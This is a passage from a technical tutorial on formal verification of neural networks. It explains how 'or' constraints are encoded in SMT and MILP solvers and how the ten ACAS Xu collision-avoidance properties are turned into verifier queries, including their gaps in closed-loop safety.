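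Each constant M is the largest amount by which an output can violate its atom. The largest value y1 can take is 2, so for y1 ≤ 0.25, M is 2 − 0.25 = 1.75. Interval arithmetic only shows that y1 is at most 4, so a verifier that relies on it would have to use 3.75. The MILP would still be correct, but its relaxation would be weaker.

Some solvers also accept *indicator constraints*, such as "if d1 = 1 then y1 ≥ 1.5", which spare the user from choosing M. The commercial solver MOSEK goes further and accepts a whole disjunction of conjunctions as one constraint, provided that every atom is a linear equation or inequality. MOSEK's *Disjunctive constraints*, a page of its manual, treats the indicator constraint as a special case:

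(d1 = 1 ∧ y1 ≥ 1.5) ∨ (d1 = 0)

According to the manual, most such constraints are equivalent to a MILP through big-M, and writing the big-M version directly may be more efficient if the user knows a suitable constant. Another example in the manual is t = |x|, written as (x ≥ 0 ∧ t = x) ∨ (x ≤ 0 ∧ t = −x). If x is unbounded, no rational MILP can describe this set. SCIP, another mixed-integer solver, similarly provides a constraint that joins other constraints with "or", through *cons_disjunction.h* in its programming interface.

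### Why the relaxation is loose

A MILP solver begins by letting the binaries take fractional values. With d1 = d2 = 0.5, the four switched constraints become

0.75 ≤ y1 ≤ 1.125 and 0.25 ≤ y2 ≤ 1.25.

The input x = 1 gives y1 = y2 = 1, which satisfies all of them. But 1 is less than 1.5 and more than 0.25, so these outputs are in neither group. The network part of this solution is correct, with h1 = 1, h2 = 0 and the right integer values for both ReLU binaries. Only the "or" is violated, and the solver has to branch on d1 or d2 to enforce it.

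The relaxation gets looser with more groups. With k groups, every binary can be 1/k in the relaxation, which gives each atom a slack of (1 − 1/k)·M. With ten groups, an atom can be violated by up to 90% of M. Tight constants help because the slack is proportional to M. If M were 3.75 instead of 1.75, the upper limit on y1 at d2 = 0.5 would be 2.125, which excludes nothing.

Could a better formulation exclude x = 1? The tightest possible relaxation of a union is its *convex hull*, the smallest convex region that contains all the groups. The formulation with one copy of the point per polytope, which showed earlier that MILP can describe any finite union of polytopes, has exactly this relaxation. If (u1, u2) is the copy of the outputs for group 1 and (v1, v2) the copy for group 2, it reads:

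```
y1 = u1 + v1,           y2 = u2 + v2,        d1 + d2 = 1
1.5·d1 ≤ u1 ≤ 2·d1,     0 ≤ u2 ≤ 0.5·d1
0 ≤ v1 ≤ 0.25·d2,       0.5·d2 ≤ v2 ≤ 2·d2
```

When d1 and d2 are fractional, dividing (u1, u2) by d1 gives a point in group 1, and dividing (v1, v2) by d2 gives a point in group 2. The outputs are therefore a weighted average of one point from each group, and the convex hull consists of exactly these averages.

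On its own, this doesn't help with the toy query. The outputs (1, 1) are the midpoint of (2, 0), in group 1, and (0, 2), in group 2, so every convex region containing both groups also contains (1, 1). In this example, the big-M constraints already describe the same hull.

What the formulation lacks is a fact about the network. The outputs (0, 2) are impossible, because y2 never exceeds y1. If we impose that fact on the copies too, by adding u2 ≤ u1 and v2 ≤ v1, then

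0.5·d2 ≤ v2 ≤ v1 ≤ 0.25·d2,

which is only possible if d2 = 0. The linear program now rules out group 2 without branching, and x = 1 goes with it.

The tighter formulation adds kn continuous variables when it copies n variables for each of k groups. Here it was enough to copy the two outputs and one inequality, because the useful fact was easy to spot. In a network with 300 ReLUs, it may be unclear which facts matter, and copying just the ReLUs' outputs for ten groups adds 3,000 variables. Copying the entire network for each group produces a MILP that amounts to all the separate queries side by side.

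The same trade-off appears inside the network, since a ReLU is an "or" of two groups of constraints. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) shows that Ehlers's verifier relaxes each ReLU to its convex hull, while Reluplex uses a looser region. For h1 with −2 ≤ x ≤ 2, Reluplex's only upper limit is h1 ≤ 2, while the hull has h1 ≤ (x + 2)/2. At x = 0, where the true value is 0, the hull allows h1 to reach 1 and Reluplex's region allows it to reach 2.

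### Building the "or" into the network

The remaining encoding moves the Boolean structure from the query into the network. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Lu and colleagues, 2020) reduces every property to a canonical form, in which the network has a single output s and the property is that s is always positive.

For a single inequality such as y1 > 0.25, an appended linear unit computes s = y1 − 0.25, which is positive exactly when the inequality holds. An "or" becomes the maximum of such values, which is positive exactly when at least one of them is, and an "and" becomes the minimum, which is positive exactly when all of them are. Applying these rules repeatedly covers any Boolean formula over linear inequalities on the outputs.

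The canonical form encodes the property rather than the query. Negating the forbidden region gives

(y1 < 1.5 ∨ y2 > 0.5) ∧ (y1 > 0.25 ∨ y2 < 0.5),

so the appended units compute

```
m1 = max(1.5 − y1,  y2 − 0.5)
m2 = max(y1 − 0.25, 0.5 − y2)
s  = min(m1, m2)
```

Here m1 is positive when the outputs avoid group 1, and m2 when they avoid group 2. A few inputs show how it works:

| x | y1 | y2 | m1 | m2 | s |
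|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 2 | 0 | −0.5 | 1.75 | −0.5 |
| 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 1.125 | 0.125 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.5 |

The minimum of s over all inputs is −0.5, at x = −2, so the property is false. The smallest value of m2 is 0.125, at x = 0.375, which is as close as the network comes to group 2.

Bunel and colleagues interpret a positive minimum of s as the margin by which the property holds. The size of this margin depends on how one writes the atoms. Replacing y1 > 0.25 with the equivalent 4·y1 > 1 multiplies that atom's contribution by four, and in a property that mixes distances with angles, the margin has no natural unit. Such rescaling doesn't change the sign of the minimum, and a yes/no answer needs only the sign. A branch-and-bound solver can therefore discard any case where its lower bound on s is above 0, and stop as soon as it finds an input with s ≤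 0.

Maximum and minimum units don't require a new kind of solver, since

max(p, q) = q + max(0, p − q) and min(p, q) = p − max(0, p − q).

Each two-input unit needs one ReLU, plus some way to carry the other term forward. The toy network grows from two ReLUs to five. The canonical form lets one procedure handle a property with several "or" clauses, while Katz and colleagues had to break such properties into separate queries. Bunel and colleagues point out that the form doesn't make a problem easier to solve.

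Of the three added units, the two maximums are easier to handle than the minimum. Minimising s favours small values of m1 and m2, so a solver can replace m2 = max(y1 − 0.25, 0.5 − y2) with two linear constraints, m2 ≥ y1 − 0.25 and m2 ≥ 0.5 − y2, and treat m1 the same way. Neither maximum needs a binary variable. Only the minimum requires a choice of which of m1 and m2 to push below zero, which is the same choice as between group 1 and group 2. A verifier that mechanically turns all three units into ReLUs may spend effort on unnecessary splits.

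### Negation swaps "and" and "or"

The maximum units came from an "or" in the property and yet turned out to be the easy ones. Negation explains this, because it exchanges the two connectives:

¬(A ∧ B) = ¬A ∨ ¬B and ¬(A ∨ B) = ¬A ∧ ¬B.

Because the solver's query is the negation of the requirement, an "or" in the requirement becomes an "and" in the query, and vice versa. For example, suppose a network has five output scores and the requirement is that score 1, which belongs to a dangerous action, is never the largest. Score 1 must then be below score 2, 3, 4 or 5, which is a four-way "or". The query is that score 1 is at least as large as each of the others, a single conjunction that even the most restrictive verifier accepts.

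For robustness of an image classifier, by contrast, the correct digit's score must exceed each of the other nine digits' scores, which is an "and" of nine atoms. The query is the negation, that at least one of the nine scores equals or exceeds the correct digit's. *Verification of DNNs with Marabou* (Isac, 2026) therefore writes it as a disjunction over the other classes. Nine groups of one atom each are still manageable, because each group can be run as a separate query.

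Difficulties arise when the requirement itself is a disjunction of conjunctions. Suppose a controller has two outputs and ten permitted operating regions, each a rectangle in the plane of those outputs. The outputs must lie in rectangle 1, or in rectangle 2, and so on up to rectangle 10. Each rectangle is an "and" of four inequalities, one for each side.

The query asks whether the outputs can lie outside all ten rectangles. A point is outside a rectangle if it is too far left, too far right, too low or too high, so the query is an "and" of ten clauses with four atoms each. To turn it into a disjunction of conjunctions, one has to choose one atom from every clause, and there are

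4¹⁰ = 1,048,576

ways to do this. At one second per query, checking them one after another would take about twelve days. Many of these conjunctions are redundant. Being to the left of two rectangles, for instance, is the same as being to the left of whichever one starts further left. A program could simplify the list before calling the solver, but this takes extra work, and the savings depend on the shape of the property.

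The other encodings don't expand the formula:

| Encoding of the ten clauses | What it adds to the network's constraints |
|---|---|
| One query per conjunction | up to 1,048,576 separate queries |
| SMT formula | 10 clauses, containing 40 atoms |
| Big-M | 40 binary variables, 40 big-M constraints and 10 sums |
| Convex hull of each clause | 40 binary variables and 80 copied outputs |
| Min and max units | 39 two-input units |

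The last number comes from adding up the two-input units. Each rectangle needs three to take the minimum of four numbers, and taking the maximum over ten rectangles needs another nine. For the convex hull, the table assumes a separate formulation for each clause. The hull of the whole forbidden region would be tighter, but the standard formulation would need a copy of the variables for each of the million conjunctions.

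A compact encoding leaves the solver to search the million combinations. An SMT solver may derive after a few attempts that no input can put the outputs to the left of rectangle 3, and a single clause then removes a quarter of the combinations. A MILP solver can cut off many combinations with one bound, but it starts from a weak relaxation because all four binary variables of a clause can be 0.25. In the worst case, either search can still take exponential time.

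### What the tools accept

*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) defines a shared query format in which "and" and "or" can nest as freely as in linear real arithmetic. Individual verifiers have been more restrictive.

Reluplex's core procedure decides conjunctions of linear atoms and ReLU relations. Katz and colleagues point out that the DPLL(T) architecture can extend it to arbitrary formulas through *splitting on demand*, which lets the theory solver pass case splits to the Boolean engine. Their implementation used this mechanism to split ReLUs. For the collision-avoidance properties, they expressed an "or" as several conjunctive queries.

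Ehlers's verifier, Planet, also takes only conjunctions, which Ehlers describes as a simplification. Any other combination goes into an added network output. That output is non-negative when the query's condition holds, so an "or" becomes a maximum, where Bunel and colleagues would use a minimum. Unlike Reluplex, Planet supports maximum units directly.

MIPVerify, the MILP verifier by Tjeng and colleagues, accepts a conjunction or disjunction of linear properties. Read literally, this excludes nested combinations, but the tool also accepts maximum units, which can encode any nesting within the network. Tjeng and colleagues do something similar for robustness by requiring the correct label's score to be below the maximum of the others, which expresses the nine-way "or" as a single maximum.

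MILP can encode y = max(x₁, …, xₘ) with one binary variable aᵢ per input. For every i, the constraints include y ≥ xᵢ and a big-M constraint that enforces y ≤ xᵢ if aᵢ = 1. The binaries must add up to 1, so the one that equals 1 identifies a largest input. Bounds on the inputs can reduce the number of binaries needed. For example, if one label's score is at most 3 and another's is at least 4, the first cannot be the maximum and needs no binary.

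The same formulation can state a disjunction of conjunctions. Tjeng and colleagues allow an attack to aim for any label in a chosen set, so some label in the set must score at least as high as every other label. With three target labels out of ten, this is an "or" of three conjunctions of nine atoms each. One can state it with a maximum over all ten scores and one more linear constraint that makes the binaries of the three target labels sum to 1.

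Marabou, the successor to Reluplex, accepts an "or" directly. It originally supported only ReLU and maximum constraints. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) lists more than ten types of non-linear constraint, including disjunctions of conjunctions. A user enters a disjunction through the Python interface as a list of groups, each a list of linear constraints. The example in the documentation requires every pixel of an image to be either 0 or 1, so the "or" can apply to inputs as well as outputs. Isac warns in a July 2026 tutorial that this documentation is outdated, so the exact commands may have changed.

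Marabou can treat the same disjunction in either of the two ways compared here. By default, it splits on the groups much as it splits on ReLUs. During preprocessing, it adds auxiliary variables so that choosing a case changes variable bounds rather than adding equations. The toy groups already have this form, since y1 ≥ 1.5 and y2 ≤ 0.5 are bounds on the outputs. With the `--milp` option, Marabou instead translates the preprocessed query into a MILP and passes it to the commercial solver Gurobi. Marabou can also produce proof certificates for unsatisfiable queries that contain disjunctions.

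Marabou accepts the "or" but doesn't necessarily search it the way a general SMT solver would. In 2024, Wu and colleagues were still integrating full conflict-driven clause learning, which lets an SMT solver permanently discard group 2 of the toy query after two conflicts. A user of that version could state the ten-rectangle query compactly, as ten disjunctions of four atoms, but couldn't rely on learned clauses to keep the search short.

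## How are the ten ACAS Xu properties stated?

The ten properties on which Katz and colleagues tested Reluplex contain most of the Boolean shapes from the previous section. They are still in use, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an ACAS Xu benchmark among those the competing verifiers attempted.

### The system

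ACAS Xu is the version of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X for unmanned aircraft. It steers one aircraft, the ownship, away from another, the intruder. It issues one of five advisories once a second: clear of conflict (COC), weak left (WL), weak right (WR), strong left (SL) or strong right (SR). COC means no turn is necessary. A weak turn changes the heading by 1.5 degrees per second and a strong turn by 3 degrees per second.

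The original ACAS Xu design looks up the advisory in a table of scores for 120 million situations. *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2018) reports that this table takes over 2 GB even after heavy downsampling, which is too much for certified avionics hardware. Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen therefore trained a neural network to approximate the scores. Their first network needed only 2.4 MB but took 50 times as long as a table lookup, so they divided the table into 45 parts and trained a small network on each.

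The previous advisory and τ, the time in seconds until the aircraft lose vertical separation, determine which network runs. The previous advisory has five possible values, in the order COC, WL, WR, SL, SR, and τ has nine: 0, 1, 5, 10, 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100. Katz and colleagues write N₂,₃ for the network with the second previous advisory and the third value of τ, so this network runs when the previous advisory was weak left (WL) and τ is 5.

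Each network then has five inputs. Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, take their ranges from the training data:

| Input | Meaning | Range |
|---|---|---|
| ρ | distance to the intruder | 0 to 60,760 feet |
| θ | direction of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
| ψ | heading of the intruder, relative to the ownship's heading | −π to π radians |
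| v_own | speed of the ownship | 100 to 1,200 feet per second |
| v_int | speed of the intruder | 0 to 1,200 feet per second |

Both angles are measured counter-clockwise, so a positive θ means the intruder is on the left. The networks that Katz and colleagues verified have six hidden layers of 50 ReLUs each, 300 in total, and one output score per advisory.

In these networks, the advisory with the lowest score is chosen. Julian and colleagues and the MathWorks documentation use the opposite convention, where the highest score is chosen. Anyone who combines a property from one source with a network from another has to check which convention each uses, because a query with the wrong convention is still valid. With the convention reversed, "COC is not the advisory" becomes "COC is not the worst option", which is a much weaker requirement.

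### The properties and their input regions

The appendix of the Reluplex paper defines each property by an input region, an output condition and a list of networks. In the table below, π stands for the paper's 3.141592, and any input without a stated bound can take any value in its full range.

| No. | Property in words | Input region | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the COC score is at most 1500 | ρ ≥ 55947.691, v_own ≥ 1145, v_int ≤ 60 | all 45 |
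| 2 | In the same situation, COC never has the worst score | as in property 1 | the 36 whose previous advisory is not COC |
| 3 | If the intruder is directly ahead and approaching, the advisory is not COC | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ ≥ 3.10, v_own ≥ 980, v_int ≥ 960 | all except N₁,₇, N₁,₈ and N₁,₉ |
| 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead and moving away more slowly than the ownship, the advisory is not COC | 1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800, −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06, ψ = 0, v_own ≥ 1000, 700 ≤ v_int ≤ 800 | as in property 3 |
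| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is SR | 250 ≤ ρ ≤ 400, 0.2 ≤ θ ≤ 0.4, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005, v_own ≤ 400, v_int ≤ 400 | N₁,₁ |
| 6 | If the intruder is sufficiently far away, the advisory is COC | 12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000, 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π or −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005 | N₁,₁ |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | full range | N₁,₉ |
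| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the previous advisory was WL, the advisory is COC or WL | −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π, −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1, v_own ≥ 600, v_int ≥ 600 | N₂,₉ |
| 9 | If an intruder is nearby, the advisory is SL even if the previous one was WR | 2000 ≤ ρ ≤ 7000, −0.4 ≤ θ ≤ −0.14, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01, v_own ≤ 150, v_int ≤ 150 | N₃,₃ |
| 10 | If the intruder is far away, the advisory is COC | ρ ≥ 36000, 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π, −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.01, v_own ≥ 900, v_int ≥ 600 | N₄,₅ |

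The choice of network is part of the property. Properties 7 and 8 have no input constraint requiring large vertical separation, because the ninth value of τ, 100 seconds, already implies it. Properties 3 and 4 leave out the networks where the previous advisory was COC and the aircraft have at least a minute before they lose vertical separation, because COC may be a sensible answer there.

Several regions are narrower than their verbal descriptions imply. Property 4 fixes ψ at exactly 0, so a proof doesn't cover an intruder whose heading differs by a thousandth of a radian. Property 3 covers headings from 3.10 to π, which are within about 2.4 degrees of head-on, but only on one side. An intruder with ψ = −3.12 is also within 2.4 degrees of head-on but lies outside the region. By volume, property 3 covers about one forty-millionth of the input ranges, whereas property 7 covers all of them.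 Property 6 extends slightly too far. Bak and Tran note that the system commands COC by default beyond 60,760 feet, so the network isn't used in the last 1,240 feet of the region.

The networks take normalised inputs, so entering these numbers directly will usually produce the wrong query. CAISAR's *Functional properties of ACAS-Xu*, a tutorial for a platform that passes one specification to several verifiers, gives the converted values. For property 1, the normalised distance must be at least 0.6, the ownship's speed at least 0.45 and the intruder's speed at most −0.45. The odd figure of 55947.691 feet is 0.6 converted back into feet. The output threshold of 1500 becomes about 3.991. Only property 1 needs its output threshold converted, because the others compare scores with one another, and putting all the scores on a common scale doesn't change which is lower.

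The conversion is linear because it subtracts one constant and divides by another. In both SMT and MILP, one can convert the bounds by hand, as in the tutorial, or add five equations to the query and keep the properties in feet and radians. The queries below use the original units and assume that the network's encoding includes the conversion.

### From output conditions to queries

To negate the output conditions, one has to decide what happens in a tie. Here a score counts as lowest if no other score is lower, so two scores can both be lowest. The queries are then:

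| No. | Output condition | Query on the outputs | Convex pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | COC ≤ 1500 | COC > 1500 | 1 |
| 2 | COC is not highest | COC ≥ each of the other four | 1 |
| 3 | COC is not lowest | COC ≤ each of the other four | 1 |
| 4 | COC is not lowest | COC ≤ each of the other four | 1 |
| 5 | SR is lowest | at least one of the other four < SR | 4 |
| 6 | COC is lowest | at least one of the other four < COC | 8 |
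| 7 | neither SL nor SR is lowest | SL is lowest or SR is lowest | 2 |
| 8 | COC is lowest or WL is lowest | neither COC nor WL is lowest | 3 |
| 9 | SL is lowest | at least one of the other four < SL | 4 |
| 10 | COC is lowest | at least one of the other four < COC | 4 |

The last column counts the conjunctions needed to describe the query, including its input region. Property 6 has eight because its two ranges of θ combine with four possible winning advisories. A verifier that accepts only conjunctions needs one run per conjunction for each network. Properties 1 to 4 take 165 runs (45 + 36 + 42 + 42) and the other six take 25, for a total of 190. Some tools split the query automatically. For example, CAISAR splits disjunctive goals before it calls Marabou, on the grounds that Marabou doesn't support them, although Marabou 2.0 does.

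The same tutorial treats ties in property 3 inconsistently. Its text first expresses the property as "COC is greater than or equal to at least one other score", which a tie satisfies. The specification file that follows defines the minimum with ≤ and then negates it, so COC must be strictly greater than some other score and a tie violates the property. The two formulas are therefore not equivalent, although an exact tie is unlikely in a trained network.

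### Properties 1 and 3: a single conjunction

In the queries below, NETWORK stands for the encoding of one network, with 13,000 weights and 300 ReLUs. In SMT, each ReLU can be an "or", as in the toy query. Katz and colleagues used the equivalent if-then-else construct of SMT-LIB, the standard input language of SMT solvers:

```
(assert (= y (ite (>= x 0) x 0)))
```

This sets y to x if x ≥ 0, and to 0 otherwise. In MILP, the ReLUs in NETWORK take 300 binary variables and 1,200 constraints. When comparing with Gurobi, Katz and colleagues used two Boolean variables per ReLU and a single very large M throughout, which loosens the relaxation.

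For property 1, the SMT query is:

```
  55947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760
∧ −π ≤ θ ≤ π  ∧  −π ≤ ψ ≤ π
∧ 1145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  ∧  0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60
∧ NETWORK
∧ COC > 1500
```

The upper limit on ρ and several other bounds come from the full input ranges, and only the MILP needs them. The MILP version moves the strict inequality into the objective:

```
maximise    COC
subject to  55947.691 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760
            −π ≤ θ ≤ π,   −π ≤ ψ ≤ π
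            1145 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,   0 ≤ v_int ≤ 60
            NETWORK
```

The property holds if the maximum is at most 1500. If the solver finishes, the designer can also use the maximum to see how close the score comes to the threshold.

Neither version determines which advisory the aircraft receives. A COC score of 1400 satisfies property 1 even if the score for a strong turn is 10, in which case the strong turn wins. Properties 2 to 4 do compare the scores, and for property 3 the SMT query is:

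```
  1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
∧ −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06  ∧  3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
∧ 980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  ∧  960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
∧ NETWORK
∧ COC ≤ WL  ∧  COC ≤ WR  ∧  COC ≤ SL  ∧  COC ≤ SR
```

For the MILP, replace each "and" with a new line:

```
find a point with
            1500 ≤ ρ ≤ 1800
            −0.06 ≤ θ ≤ 0.06,   3.10 ≤ ψ ≤ π
            980 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,   960 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
            NETWORK
            COC ≤ WL,   COC ≤ WR,   COC ≤ SL,   COC ≤ SR
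```

All the inequalities are non-strict, so the MILP needs no objective, and the property adds no binary variables beyond those for the ReLUs. The two queries are identical except for NETWORK. Property 4 differs from property 3 only in its input bounds, and property 2 differs from property 3 only in its input bounds and the direction of the four comparisons.

Property 2 is easy to state but wrong as a requirement. Reluplex found violations in 35 of the 36 networks, yet Katz and colleagues report that this behaviour turned out to be acceptable. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so if the last advisory was a turn, COC can get the worst score even when the intruder is far away.

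### Properties 6 and 7: an "or" in the query

Property 6 is the only one of the ten with an "or" in its input region. Its SMT query has two disjunctions, one for the direction of the intruder and one for the winning advisory:

```
  12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000
∧ ((0.7 ≤ θ ∧ θ ≤ π) ∨ (−π ≤ θ ∧ θ ≤ −0.7))
∧ −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005
∧ 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  ∧  0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
∧ NETWORK
∧ (WL < COC ∨ WR < COC ∨ SL < COC ∨ SR < COC)
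```

The first "or" comes from how the system measures angles. The two ranges of θ together form a single arc that covers everything except the 40 degrees on each side of the ownship's nose. The arc is written as two ranges because θ jumps from π to −π directly behind the aircraft.

In the MILP, a binary variable e selects the range of θ, and four more select the advisory that beats COC. The inequalities between scores are strict, so the program maximises a margin t:

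```
maximise    t
subject to  12000 ≤ ρ ≤ 62000
            θ ≥  0.7 − (π + 0.7)(1 − e)
            θ ≤ −0.7 + (π + 0.7) e
            −π ≤ ψ ≤ −π + 0.005
            100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,   0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
            NETWORK
            t ≤ COC − WL + M(1 − d1)
            t ≤ COC − WR + M(1 − d2)
            t ≤ COC − SL + M(1 − d3)
            t ≤ COC − SR + M(1 − d4)
            d1 + d2 + d3 + d4 = 1
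```

If e = 1, the constraints on θ give 0.7 ≤ θ ≤ π, and if e = 0, they give −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.7. If d1 = 1, t is at most COC − WL, and the other three limits on t have no effect. M can be the largest value that any of the four differences can reach minus the smallest. The optimal t is then the largest amount by which COC's score exceeds another advisory's, and the property holds if that amount is zero or negative.

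The relaxation is loose on the input side. At e = 0.5 it allows every θ between about −1.22 and 1.22, including θ = 0, where the intruder is straight ahead, which the property excludes. Solving a separate MILP for each range removes e and avoids this problem, but requires encoding the network twice.

For property 7, the input region is simple and the "or" joins two longer conjunctions:

```
  0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760  ∧  −π ≤ θ ≤ π  ∧  −π ≤ ψ ≤ π
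∧ 100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200  ∧  0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
∧ NETWORK
∧ (  (SR ≤ COC ∧ SR ≤ WL ∧ SR ≤ WR ∧ SR ≤ SL)
   ∨ (SL ≤ COC ∧ SL ≤ WL ∧ SL ≤ WR ∧ SL ≤ SR) )
```

A single binary d is enough for the MILP:

```
find a point with
            0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760,   −π ≤ θ ≤ π,   −π ≤ ψ ≤ π
            100 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,   0 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
            NETWORK
            SR ≤ COC + M(1 − d)       SL ≤ COC + M d
            SR ≤ WL  + M(1 − d)       SL ≤ WL  + M d
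            SR ≤ WR  + M(1 − d)       SL ≤ WR  + M d
            SR ≤ SL  + M(1 − d)       SL ≤ SR  + M d
```

If d = 1, strong right must have the lowest score, and if d = 0, strong left must.

Both versions can drop the comparison between SR and SL. If SR is at most COC, WL and WR, but SL is lower still, then SL is also at most those three. A strong turn has the lowest score either way, so the input is a violation. This leaves two groups of three atoms each. The groups now overlap, but this is harmless because the query only checks whether any violation exists.

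### Property 8: from sixteen conjunctions to three

Property 8 allows two advisories. Its output condition, "COC is lowest or WL is lowest", written out in full, is a disjunction of conjunctions:

```
  (COC ≤ WL ∧ COC ≤ WR ∧ COC ≤ SL ∧ COC ≤ SR)
∨ (WL ≤ COC ∧ WL ≤ WR ∧ WL ≤ SL ∧ WL ≤ SR)
```

Its negation consists of two clauses of four atoms:

```
  (WL < COC ∨ WR < COC ∨ SL < COC ∨ SR < COC)
∧ (COC < WL ∨ WR < WL ∨ SL < WL ∨ SR < WL)
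```

An SMT solver can take these two clauses as they are. Expanding them into conjunctions, with one atom from each clause, gives 4 × 4 = 16, most of which turn out to be redundant:

| Score below COC | Score below WL | Conjunctions | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| WL | COC | 1 | impossible, since each would be below the other |
| WL | WR, SL or SR | 3 | the turn in the second column is below both |
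| WR, SL or SR | COC | 3 | the turn in the first column is below both |
| WR, SL or SR | the same one | 3 | that turn is below both |
| WR, SL or SR | a different one | 6 | the lower of the two turns is below both |

In the second row, for example, WR < WL and WL < COC together imply WR < COC. In the last row, if WR < COC and SL < WL, the lower of WR and SL is below both COC and WL. If WR and SL are equal, both are below COC and WL.

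Every possible case therefore has one of the three forbidden turns scoring below both permitted advisories. Conversely, if such a turn exists, neither COC nor WL is lowest. The query on the outputs is equivalent to

```
  (WR < COC ∧ WR < WL)
∨ (SL < COC ∧ SL < WL)
∨ (SR < COC ∧ SR < WL)
```

with three conjunctions of two atoms. There is a quicker way to see this. Some advisory always has the lowest score, and if it is neither COC nor WL, it must be one of the other three.

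The shorter form also helps the MILP. A direct translation of the two clauses needs eight binaries, one per atom. The simplified query needs three:

```
maximise    t
subject to  0 ≤ ρ ≤ 60760
            −π ≤ θ ≤ −0.75π,   −0.1 ≤ ψ ≤ 0.1
            600 ≤ v_own ≤ 1200,   600 ≤ v_int ≤ 1200
            NETWORK
            t ≤ COC − WR + M(1 − d1)      t ≤ WL − WR + M(1 − d1)
            t ≤ COC − SL + M(1 − d2)      t ≤ WL − SL + M(1 − d2)
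            t ≤ COC − SR + M(1 − d3)      t ≤ WL − SR + M(1 − d3)
            d1 + d2 + d3 = 1
```

A positive maximum means that, for some input, the network ranks a forbidden turn above both permitted advisories. Reluplex found such an input for N₂,₉. Katz and colleagues report that the network disagreed with the original lookup table on that input, that simulations had already shown the discrepancy, and that retraining would address it.

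The same reasoning applies whenever a property permits k of the five advisories. Expanding the clauses gives 4ᵏ conjunctions, but 5 − k are enough, one for each forbidden advisory. This reduces 64 conjunctions to 2 when three advisories are permitted, and 256 to 1 when four are. A general-purpose program that converts formulas to disjunctive normal form may not find this simplification, because the simplification depends on the ordering of the scores as well as on the Boolean structure.

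### Why both formalisms can state all ten

Every atom in the ten queries either compares one variable with a constant or compares two scores. These atoms are all linear. Linear arithmetic also allows more complex conditions, such as 2·WL + SL ≤ 3·COC, but the queries don't use them. Since the inputs are bounded and an objective can handle the strict inequalities, linear real arithmetic and MILP can both state all ten properties. For properties 2 to 4, the two differ only in how they encode the ReLUs.

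The conditions are this simple partly because of the inputs the designers chose. The network receives the intruder's distance ρ and direction as inputs, so "between 1,500 and 1,800 feet away" is a pair of bounds on ρ. If the inputs were the intruder's coordinates, the same condition would describe a ring, which no finite set of linear constraints can describe exactly.

The input and output conditions are also separate in every property, so none relates a score to a distance, for instance by requiring the COC score to rise as the intruder gets closer. Each property concerns one run of one network. This is all a single query in this form needs to cover, but it leaves out most of what happens in an actual encounter.

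### What the ten properties leave out

Two aircraft can collide even if all ten properties hold. Bak and Tran define a near mid-air collision as a horizontal distance below 500 feet with τ = 0, and none of the ten properties requires the system to prevent one. Property 5 applies when such a near collision has already happened, since it covers distances from 250 to 400 feet and tests the network for τ = 0.

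Property 3 requires a turn when the intruder is straight ahead, but the turn may come too late. The two aircraft approach each other at more than 1,900 feet per second from at most 1,800 feet away, so they meet in less than a second. In that time, a strong turn moves the ownship sideways by only about 20 feet. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, they will have a near mid-air collision whichever advisory the network gives. The property is still a reasonable check, because COC would clearly be wrong, but proving it is no evidence that the aircraft will miss each other.

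Properties of this kind are called open-loop because they concern a single execution of the network. *Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Neural Network Verification* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) describes the loop that these properties omit. The network issues an advisory, the aircraft fly for one second, and the system computes new distances and angles for the next execution. The advisory just issued becomes the previous advisory, which helps determine which network runs next. If the aircraft are at the same altitude, τ stays at 0 and the system switches among five networks. Otherwise τ also changes, and the system can use all 45 networks.

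A property of a single network run does not restrict the sequence of advisories over several runs. Suppose the intruder is straight ahead and the system alternates between weak left and weak right every second. Each advisory satisfies property 3, which only requires that COC not be chosen, but the turns cancel out and the ownship flies almost straight on. The system takes the previous advisory as an input partly to prevent this. Sheikhi and Bak explain that this input lets the networks favour the last command, which reduces rapid switching at the boundaries between advisories. The same bias made property 2 fail, and none of the ten properties tests whether it reduces switching over several seconds.

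Bak and Tran analysed the full loop and found near mid-air collisions in these sequences, even with perfect sensors, an ownship that follows every advisory at once, and an intruder that flies straight ahead at constant speed. In one case, the ownship was already moving away from the intruder's path when the system turned it back into that path. In another, the advisory changed from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as θ jumped between −π and π. Bak and Tran suspect that this jump caused the collision. The same discontinuity splits the input region of property 6 in two, but an open-loop property can't describe an aircraft crossing it.

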